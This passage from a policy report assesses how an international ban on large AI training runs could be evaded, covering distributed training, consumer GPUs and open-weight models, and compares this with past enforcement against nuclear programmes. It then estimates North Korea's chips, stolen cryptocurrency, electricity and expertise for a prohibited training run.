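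At $30,000 per H100, the chips needed to do 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would cost about $2.4 billion. If a ban slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, then after fifteen years the chips needed to train the same model in a year would cost about $5.5 million at unchanged prices. If compute per dollar also improved by 1.3 times a year, they would cost about $110,000. This is why MIRI's treaty restricts research on chips as well as on algorithms.

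A growing stock of chips also shortens breakout time, which is how long a country that secretly resumed development would need to catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's model of a pause, compute doubles every six months, and breakout time falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 months after two years. Deterring a secret restart therefore takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months, which is still short of the five years intended in Plan A.

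Gan's inputs are illustrative, and he doesn't claim that they predict how long a real agreement would last. A ban that capped chip production would give countries more time than they have in his model. Algorithmic progress would give them less, because it has much the same effect as adding chips.

### Many small sites and consumer chips

Training normally needs fast connections between chips, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of a model and exchange results only occasionally, so the sites can be far apart. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. Barnett reports that leading companies and smaller groups have continued to publish better methods since then.

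Distributed training lets a violator use sites that are hard to find, though it doesn't reduce the total compute required. Five clusters of 16 H100s, each the largest that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, could together do 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if the slow connections between them didn't slow the training. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take 5,000 such clusters, or about 80 clusters just below the size at which Aguirre's proposal requires a licence.

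Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, so that large models don't fit on them, or reducing the number of chips they may contain. Internet providers could also look for the regular data transfers that distributed training requires, although a competent violator might disguise them.

Consumer graphics cards would become a problem later. Assume a gaming card does a fifth as much work as an H100. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a model that first took 10²⁷ FLOP could be trained ten years later on 27 gaming cards in three months. Inspectors couldn't check every gaming computer, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. If the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, training the same model after fifteen years would still take about 900 cards running for a year. More cards would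 be needed in practice, because gaming cards have less memory than AI chips and slower connections between them.

### Open-weight models already released

A violator could also start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. MIRI's treaty would prohibit repeating the training runs that produced DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but copies of both models would remain on hard drives around the world.

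Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues estimated that China was about six months behind in late 2025, which gives a rough idea of the gap because leading Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights. If the gap stays about the same, a ban that began in 2028 would leave everyone, including states that refused to join, with models about as good as the best models of mid-2027.

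These models might not save a violator much compute, since one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP provides only 1% of the compute needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The greater risk is that someone finds a form of post-training that needs little compute and makes an existing model much more capable. Something similar happened in late 2024, when developers began training models to reason through problems step by step. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast based on the trend just before then would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

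MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training addresses this risk, but it would be hard to enforce because the 16 H100s that anyone could keep without monitoring would reach it in about six months. If somebody released a model that was already dangerous, or that others could make dangerous with that little compute, limits on training would come too late. Barnett therefore urges governments to act early, since nobody knows how to recognise such a model before someone has trained it.

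## What sanctions, sabotage and force have achieved against nuclear programmes

Governments have tried harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than of any other technology, using sanctions, sabotage, air strikes and negotiated deals. Enforcement falls to them because, as *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) notes, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has the power to enforce anything.

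### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for selling it power reactors. It had eighteen months to accept inspections but took more than six years. American satellites had already photographed a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium for bombs. The Soviet Union could have pressed harder, but it was North Korea's patron, and the United States did not yet treat the programme as urgent.

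Inspectors arrived in May 1992 and soon found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites that might show how much plutonium it had made, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it took effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor, which contained enough plutonium for about five bombs.

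The United States came close to bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said the government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it" (quoted in Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*). South Korea had considered its own raid in 1991. Aircraft could probably have destroyed the reactor, but Seoul is about 50 km from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, warned that if the United States copied Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor, "they will be coming south". American commanders expected about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months of a war.

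Instead, the two governments signed a deal, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors watch the site. In return, it was promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. It also halted work on two much larger reactors that could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. North Korea never finished them. But the promised reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly began using Pakistani technology to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb.

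The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. Washington stopped the oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty. The fuel rods were still in a known storage pond, so for a few months the United States could have bombed them. But it was about to invade Iraq, and Seoul was as exposed as in 1994. China feared that a North Korean collapse would send refugees into China and bring American troops to its border, and it opposed any penalty at the UN Security Council.

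North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, almost four years after leaving the treaty, and has tested five more since. The yields in the table are rough estimates from seismic records. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

| Test | Yield in kilotons | Main sanctions the Security Council added in response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Under 1 | Bans on trade in major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
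| May 2009 | 2 to 5 | Wider arms ban, cargo inspections, a Panel of Experts to report violations |
| February 2013 | 6 to 16 | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| January 2016 | 7 to 16 | Limits on mineral exports, inspection of all cargo |
| September 2016 | 15 to 25 | A cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | 100 to 250 | A ban on textile exports, a cap on refined oil imports |

The UN Security Council did not restrict coal, North Korea's most valuable export, until almost ten years after the country's first nuclear test, and it never cut off oil completely. China would not agree to measures that might bring down the North Korean government. The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 did hurt, and recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018, but by then North Korea had tested a bomb far more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima and missiles that could reach the United States.

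American policy also alternated between pressure and negotiation. In 2005 action by the US Treasury led a Macau bank to freeze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea walked out of disarmament talks, and Washington had the money returned in 2007 to restart them. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, says the United States avoided sanctions on important Chinese targets and later held back new ones while Trump was courting Kim Jong Un.

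By the late 2010s Russia and China had stopped supporting new sanctions. According to the same institute, they enforced the existing ones loosely at the border and obstructed UN investigations into their own companies. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts, which closed at the end of April. By then Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and it later used North Korean soldiers. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement without a UN mandate.

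North Korea now has about 60 warheads. Chinese accounts of Xi's recent summit with Kim in Pyongyang did not mention North Korean disarmament, China's stated goal for decades. In early 2026 a researcher at the United States Studies Centre asked more than 70 nuclear specialists to estimate the likelihood of six events by 2035. They gave North Korean disarmament a 3% chance, the lowest of the six.

Outsiders knew about Yongbyon for about twenty years before North Korea's first nuclear test, so detection was not the main problem. In 1994 and 2003 the United States could have found and destroyed the plutonium, but it judged that the likely war would be worse. After 2006 the bomb made an attack even more dangerous, and each year of weak sanctions gave North Korea time to build more bombs.

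### Other attempts to stop nuclear programmes

The table compares North Korea with six other countries. The delays are rough estimates, because nobody can observe how fast a programme would have advanced if others had left it alone.

| Case | Tool | Delay gained | Cost to the enforcers and others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 to 2002 | Negotiated freeze | About 8 years for plutonium | Fuel oil and two unfinished reactors | Secret enrichment, then withdrawal |
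| North Korea, since 2006 | UN and American sanctions | Unknown, probably small | Hardship for civilians | About 60 warheads |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air raid | Disputed, from none to 15 years | 11 deaths, wide condemnation | A larger, secret programme |
| Iraq, 1991 | War, inspections, sanctions | Permanent | A major war and twelve years of sanctions | Programme ended |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, interception of parts, secret talks | Permanent | Sanctions relief and normal relations | Libya gave up its equipment |
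| Syria, 2007 | Israeli air raid | Permanent so far | Little condemnation, no retaliation | Syria never rebuilt the reactor |
| South Africa, 1977 to 1991 | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions | None before it had built six bombs | Small | Its own government dismantled them |
| Pakistan, 1979 to 1998 | American aid cuts | Little or none | Strained relations with an ally | Tested bombs in 1998 |
| Iran, about 2010 | Computer sabotage | Months, perhaps up to 2 years | Small | Iran replaced the machines |
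| Iran, 2015 to 2019 | Negotiated limits | About 3 to 4 years | Sanctions relief | Collapsed after the United States left |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Air strikes and war | Unknown | Two wars, disrupted shipping and energy supplies | Major plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

Syria is the clearest case of force succeeding. Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb the al-Kibar reactor, which North Korea had helped to build. Bush had no doubt that American aircraft could do it, but feared "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel itself then destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it had started working. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few governments complained.

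In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites. Many bombs missed, according to Fuhrmann, and some plants weren't attacked because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. Inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after Iraq's defeat, but in 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at one surviving enrichment plant. A bombing campaign in 1998 was meant to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes, but seems to have hit only one site relevant to nuclear weapons.

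Libya had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but had hardly begun to use them. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying more parts. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States to end years of sanctions, and that December he gave up the programme. Rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed him in 2011. North Korea's government cited his fate as proof that disarming had been a mistake.

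South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and then destroyed all of it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union considered attacking a South African nuclear plant and asked the United States for help, but the United States refused. Joint diplomatic pressure stopped a planned test in 1977, but South Africa went on to build six bombs. Its leaders dismantled them around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and apartheid was close to its end. Sanctions probably helped to end apartheid, but there is little evidence that outsiders forced South Africa to disarm.

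Pakistan shows how competing priorities can defeat sanctions. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, but restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan to help arm the Afghan resistance. It stopped the aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Although Pakistan still acquired the bomb, Bell (2023) counts US deals to keep the Pakistani arsenal out of view among Washington's achievements in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

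India came closer to using force when Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but she called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. Khan, who had run the plant, later sold its technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya, so the failure to stop Pakistan's programme also advanced theirs.

### Iran since 2015

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, and gave inspectors wide access. Bombs normally need uranium enriched to about 90%. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019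 and reached 60% enrichment in 2021.

Sabotage had already slightly delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. The United States reportedly tried something similar in North Korea, but could not reach the country's isolated computers. Lawfare, an American legal publication, lists assassinations as well as sabotage and cyberattacks among Israel's methods against Iran, which replaced the scientists who were killed.

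In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. The first American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later claimed up to two years. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 the inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

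The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, after three rounds of negotiations. Iran responded by striking Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the attackers said they wanted both to stop a bomb and to change the government, and that the Pentagon played down the first aim. Combining the two aims makes coercion harder, because a government that expects to be overthrown anyway gains nothing by giving in.

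The results are disputed. In May the Institute for Science and International Security, another Washington think tank, concluded that the strikes had wrecked critical sites and killed people essential to weapons work (reported in Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that air strikes can delay a nuclear programme but not eliminate it. Both may be right, since a country can lose its factories and still keep enough uranium for a bomb.

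Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure. Nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since. An interim agreement in June 2026 was supposed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and that month the IAEA's head said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026) reported that the agency's board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council.

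Five months later, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany repeated the demand for inspections on 19 November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, replied that the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, according to the news agency JNS. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports a second Iranian objection, that inspectors' information could help to plan new attacks. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this objection. Russia and China agree that the military threats should end before full inspections resume, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site.

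Economic pressure has not ended the deadlock either. Okaz reports that Iranian food prices have more than doubled in a year under war and an American naval blockade. Iran still insists on keeping its enriched uranium, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the terms on offer were unacceptable to him, according to Mediafax's *Ministrul de Externe al Iranului spune că vrea să pună capăt războiului* (roughly, "Iran's foreign minister says he wants to end the war"). *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R, reports that there is no verified evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb, although Iranian officials have raised the possibility of 90% enrichment.

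### The dispute over the 1981 raid on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid had delayed Iraq's bomb by as much as 15 years. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argues that the raid achieved almost nothing and may have sped up Iraq's nuclear programme.

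The first disagreement is over how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The table shows the estimates Reiter collected and how long Iraq would have needed to collect 5 kg, which he says is enough for the most sophisticated bomb design. A simpler design would have needed more.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
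| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

All of these figures assume that nobody stopped Iraq, but Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used suspicious amounts of fuel, which France could have stopped supplying. Critics answer that Iraq had shut inspectors out for months in 1980 and could have blacked out the cameras by claiming a wartime emergency. Iraq's later success in hiding nuclear work at a site that inspectors visited regularly supports the critics, but a laboratory is easier to hide than hundreds of rod movements in front of the engineers who run the reactor.

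After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Tamsett replies that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq would not have had one by then anyway, because its scientists had not solved other problems, such as how to make the explosive lenses that compress the bomb's core.

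A simple condition separates the two sides. Suppose a programme needs W more years at its current pace. An attack raises this to V years of work at the same pace, but also makes the government work m times as fast. The attack delays the bomb only if

V ÷ m > W.

An attack that doubles the work left to build a bomb gains no time if the government then works twice as fast. After the raid on Osirak, Iraq's nuclear staff grew 17.5-fold. Had progress grown in proportion, the raid would have helped only if it made the remaining task at least 17.5 times as large. Progress grew much less than that because the new programme was grossly inefficient, as Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found from new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*. She concludes that the raid made Iraq take a harder technical route but also started a secret weapons programme, and that ten years later Iraq was close to a bomb.

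Her account now seems the most convincing, though it doesn't settle what Saddam would have done without the raid. In 1975 he had called the reactor a step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and his war with Iran might have led him to expand the programme anyway. Either way, the danger ended only with the 1991 war and the inspections that followed.

### What research says about strikes and sanctions

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarise their research on attacks on nuclear sites since 1941. They judge the results of 16 attacks. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays, but this finding rests on very few cases, as only two of the attacks, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, were peacetime air raids. Wartime attacks achieved less because attackers missed or didn't know where to aim. Strikes worked better when the programme was in one place, the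 attacker knew where it was, and the country needed foreign suppliers to rebuild.

The threat of retaliation may matter less than North Korea's history suggests. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied data for 1941 to 2000 and found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not generally deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. States attacked when they thought the other state might use the bomb. Yet Fuhrmann also writes that the prospect of severe military consequences was part of why the United States did not attack China in the 1960s or North Korea in 1994. North Korea can shell Seoul from across the border, so an average over many countries is a poor guide to its case.

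Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may give up, because rebuilding looks too expensive and suppliers stay away. A country that can already make bomb material can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to finish a weapon. Governments therefore gain most from striking early, when the danger is least certain and the legal case for an attack is weakest.

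Sanctions also seem to work best before a programme starts. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

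Looking only at sanctioned states hides this effect. If twenty governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions stops fifteen, only the five that ignored it are sanctioned, so sanctions seem to fail every time even though the threat worked on three-quarters of the governments. Other things also changed after 1980, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later the end of the Cold War, so sanctions probably aren't the whole explanation. The threat works mainly on countries that depend on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave in even after they had started nuclear weapons programmes. North Korea had hardly any American trade or aid to lose.

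Threats also work only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has weakened its own sanctions by punishing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they limited their programmes. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 have probably made this even harder to believe.

### When coercion worked

Four conditions distinguish most of the successes from the failures: the programme was discovered early, it had few targets, and the country had no powerful protector and no strong deterrent. The table leaves out South Africa, whose own government decided to end its programme.

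| Case | Found early | Few targets | Powerful protector | Strong deterrent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ended |
| Libya, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ended |
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Went secret and grew |
| Iraq, 1991 | No | No | No | No | Ended by war and inspections |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Yes | Yes | United States | Partly, risk of war with India | Built the bomb |
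| North Korea, 1994 | Yes | Yes | China | Yes, artillery near Seoul | Eight-year freeze |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | No | Russia and China, but only diplomatically | Partly, missiles and shipping | Unresolved |
| North Korea today | No | No | China and Russia | Yes, about 60 warheads | Keeps the bomb |

Eight cases can't prove a rule, especially since anyone choosing the conditions already knows how the cases ended. The conditions also aren't sufficient, because Iraq met all four in 1981 and then rebuilt its programme in places Israel didn't know about. A strike on a known site permanently ends a programme only if the government gives up or someone keeps monitoring the country afterwards.

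The conditions also tend to disappear together. A programme that survives its first years spreads to more sites, gives its owner a weapon and makes its neighbours more cautious. In 1994, North Korea still had one main site and no tested bomb, and the United States had time to act. But North Korea already had a protector and a way to hurt Seoul, which were enough to deter the United States from bombing it.

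## North Korea's chips, money, electricity and expertise

North Korea can deter attacks on its nuclear sites, but to train a prohibited AI it would need modern chips, money to buy them, electricity to run them and people who know how to train large models. Outsiders know a fair amount about its money, because stolen cryptocurrency leaves a public trail. They know much less about its chips, which no outsider seems to have counted.

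### Old chips and smuggled ones

The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean institute with ties to the country's intelligence service, studies North Korean research papers, which sometimes name the equipment used. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), an INSS report described North Korean software that recognises faces, tracks objects and imitates speech, all designed to work with little power and little data. Parameter's *North Korea uses NVIDIA GPUs to advance AI research* adds that North Korean researchers used Nvidia cards such as the "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so this is probably a misprint for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018.

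In June 2026, INSS found that most of North Korea's hardware either dated from 2016 to 2018 or was smuggled second-hand chips, according to a newsletter by the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American nonprofit. Even so, INSS thought the country probably had working systems for facial recognition, speech synthesis and visual tracking.

Those systems need far less computing than a large language model. Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2016, the Tesla P100, has about a fiftieth of the H100's peak speed. North Korea would have to run about 4,000 P100s for a year to do 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest limit in the proposals.

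Published papers may understate North Korea's computing hardware, because universities are unlikely to disclose their best smuggled equipment and military laboratories publish little. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that North Korean trading companies have been buying high-end graphics chips for agencies that oversee hacking teams or military research. Smugglers take the chips across the border from the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Jilin, because UN sanctions prohibit the trade and Chinese customs won't clear them.

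Daily NK, a Seoul news site, relied on one unnamed source in China and gave no chip models or quantities. It mentioned chips costing tens of thousands of dollars each, which is the price of a data-centre chip and far more than a gaming card costs. If the report is right, North Korea may already own some chips like the H100, but it could have ten or a thousand.

### A chatbot and a hacking group's experiments

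On 17 November 2026 North Korean television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. Kim Il Sung University and Phurunhanul Trading, a Pyongyang software company, developed it. They had exhibited it in October under a banner announcing "our style" of generative AI, a phrase that normally means a domestic product.

The model behind North Korea's Fountain of Wisdom chatbot probably came from abroad. Martyn Williams of 38 North, an American project that monitors North Korea, thinks the developers most likely used an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Exame's *Coreia do Norte apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) ("North Korea presents a chatbot that prohibits questions about politics"). His view is an informed guess, because the developers haven't disclosed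 the model or the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* doesn't rule out that they trained their own. But some open-weight models run on an ordinary PC, so the chatbot doesn't show that North Korea can train a large model. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports that 38 North also expects the country's lack of large data centres to hamper its use of the most advanced models.

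There is more direct evidence about Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency. The South Korean security company Genians spent months analysing logs from servers the group used for its attacks. It found three programs for running open-weight models locally, which keeps conversations away from foreign AI companies. The hackers had also set up one of the programs to answer questions using a collection of possibly stolen documents.

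The logs contained no large training data sets and no models that the hackers had trained or adjusted. They contained saved Korean blog posts explaining how to use AI models in ordinary programs. Genians concluded that the group was learning to add existing AI to its attacks rather than building its own. These findings are more reliable than those on smuggled chips because investigators examined the files directly. However, one hacking group may not include North Korea's best AI engineers.

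### Researchers and hackers

North Korea publishes very little AI research in international journals. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* searched a database for about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023. That ranked the country 145th out of 160, while China had about 860,000 papers. The count leaves out North Korea's domestic journals but includes some papers that only used common statistical methods.

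About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, although the UN Security Council banned most scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016. One North Korean author earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China. The collaborations that 38 North examined in detail dealt with controlling electric motors and recognising printed Chinese characters, neither of which involves training a large model.

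The North Korean government takes AI seriously. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* reports that the country has had a national AI research institute since 2013 and that many of its universities have introduced AI programmes since 2018. In a 2022 study, researchers trained software to fight simulated battles, rewarding it for winning, surviving and hitting the enemy with a high share of its artillery shells. According to RUSI's *How North Korea is Modernising its Defence*, Kim Jong Un has called AI for drones a "top-priority task", and Russia is helping North Korea to make attack drones. Programmes like these train engineers but also compete to employ them.

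Hackers are North Korea's strongest technical workforce. The Business Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that the country selects its best students for hacking teams and has thousands of hackers, though its top unit may have only a dozen or so members. Some of them could probably learn to train models. A South Korean researcher quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025) thinks it highly likely that trainee hackers already use ChatGPT under supervision.

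윤 (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (roughly, "North Korea's national cyber and AI strategy in the Kim Jong Un era"), lists shortages of data, energy and hardware as the main constraints. Data may be the least serious of these shortages for a state project. North Korea's closed network provides little data, but the country's hackers already use the internet, and public data sets of trillions of words fit on a few hard drives.

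### Stolen cryptocurrency

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in 20 minutes, a sum The Business Times equates to nearly 20% of North Korea's estimated annual economic output. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had already blamed for the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two private companies that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had reached the same conclusion within a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

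The attribution to North Korea seems solid, although Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea", as Yeni Şafak's *FBI* reported. The FBI and the companies probably relied partly on the same transaction records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

Companies and governments froze about $2.8 billion of the money, which left the hackers with about $3.6 billion. In November the US Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrict more than $1.2 billion of the frozen funds, according to TRT Haber's *FBI, ABD'nin Binance'ten çalınan 1,2 milyar dolar değerindeki kripto paraya el koyduğunu* (roughly, "FBI announces that the US has seized $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency stolen from Binance").

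North Korea won't be able to spend all of the remaining $3.6 billion. The FBI has published 628 addresses linked to the theft and asked exchanges to block transactions with them, and launderers charge fees. If blocked funds and fees came to a third, $2.4 billion would be left.

The Binance theft was exceptionally large, but North Korea also steals a lot in other years. The tracing company Elliptic linked the country to more than $2 billion in thefts during roughly the first nine months of 2025. An AI project would have to compete with weapons programmes for this money. UN experts said in 2024 that cyber thefts and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Adam Farrar, a former US National Security Council official, told The Business Times that there now seems to be enough money for ships and drones as well.

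### Electricity

South Korean government estimates put North Korea's electricity output in the early 2020s at around 25 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 2,900 MW on average. That is about 4% of South Korea's output. The true figure could be quite different, because South Korean analysts can't measure it directly. Much of the power comes from dams, which produce less in winter and during droughts, and old power lines lose some of it. Blackouts are common even in cities.

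A thousand H100s need 1 to 2 MW, depending on how much power the servers and cooling use. Diesel generators could supply that without the grid. At about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a 1 MW site would burn around 1,100 barrels of diesel a month, compared with the 500,000 barrels of refined oil that North Korea can import each year under UN sanctions.

Generators wouldn't be practical for a 100 MW site because they would burn about 1.4 million barrels of fuel a year, nearly three times the UN limit on North Korea's refined oil imports. North Korea would have to power the site from the grid or from part of a power station set aside for it, using about 3.5% of the country's electricity. The government has put weapons ahead of its people's living standards for decades and could decide to divert this power from factories and homes.

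Unreliable electricity would slow a training run but not ruin it. Engineers regularly save copies of the model, so a blackout destroys only the work done since the last copy. Frequent power cuts and unstable voltage would also damage equipment, and batteries large enough to supply 100 MW would be another expensive import.

### What two sizes of training run would cost

The table estimates the cost of a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit, and at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the limit in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal. It uses a price of $30,000 per H100, as Baker and colleagues assumed in 2025. Servers, networking, cooling and buildings roughly double the cost, and the next row doubles it again to account for smuggling. Both multipliers are round-number assumptions, and chip prices change quickly, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

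| | 10²⁴ FLOP in a month | 10²⁴ FLOP in a year | 10²⁷ FLOP in a year | 10²⁷ FLOP in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s needed | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 21,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $30 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 billion | $620 million |
| Cost of the whole site | $60 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cost if smuggling doubles it | $120 million | $10 million | $9.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
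| Power | 1 to 2 MW | 80 to 160 kW | 80 to 160 MW | 21 to 42 MW at first |
| Share of national electricity | Under 0.1% | Under 0.01% | 3% to 6% | 0.7% to 1.5% at first |

The five-year column allows for 10% of the remaining chips failing each year.

North Korea could easily afford the smaller run. Even at smugglers' prices, a site that could finish it in a month would cost about 3% of the unfrozen Binance money. Ten ordinary servers could do the same work in a year.

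A site that could finish the larger run in a year would cost more than the unfrozen Binance money at normal prices, and more than the entire theft at smugglers' prices. North Korea could afford the run by spreading it over five years, because it would need only about a quarter as many chips. But it would then be using old chips for most of that time, and better training methods might make its early work obsolete.

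### Which shortage matters most

The main obstacle to a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is getting the chips. This seems only modestly difficult, because the 1,776 smuggled chips that Epoch AI traced to Alan Hao Hsu's scheme would have been more than enough. Expertise could also be an obstacle, but a few dozen capable engineers might be able to follow the detailed accounts that developers have published of how to train models this size.

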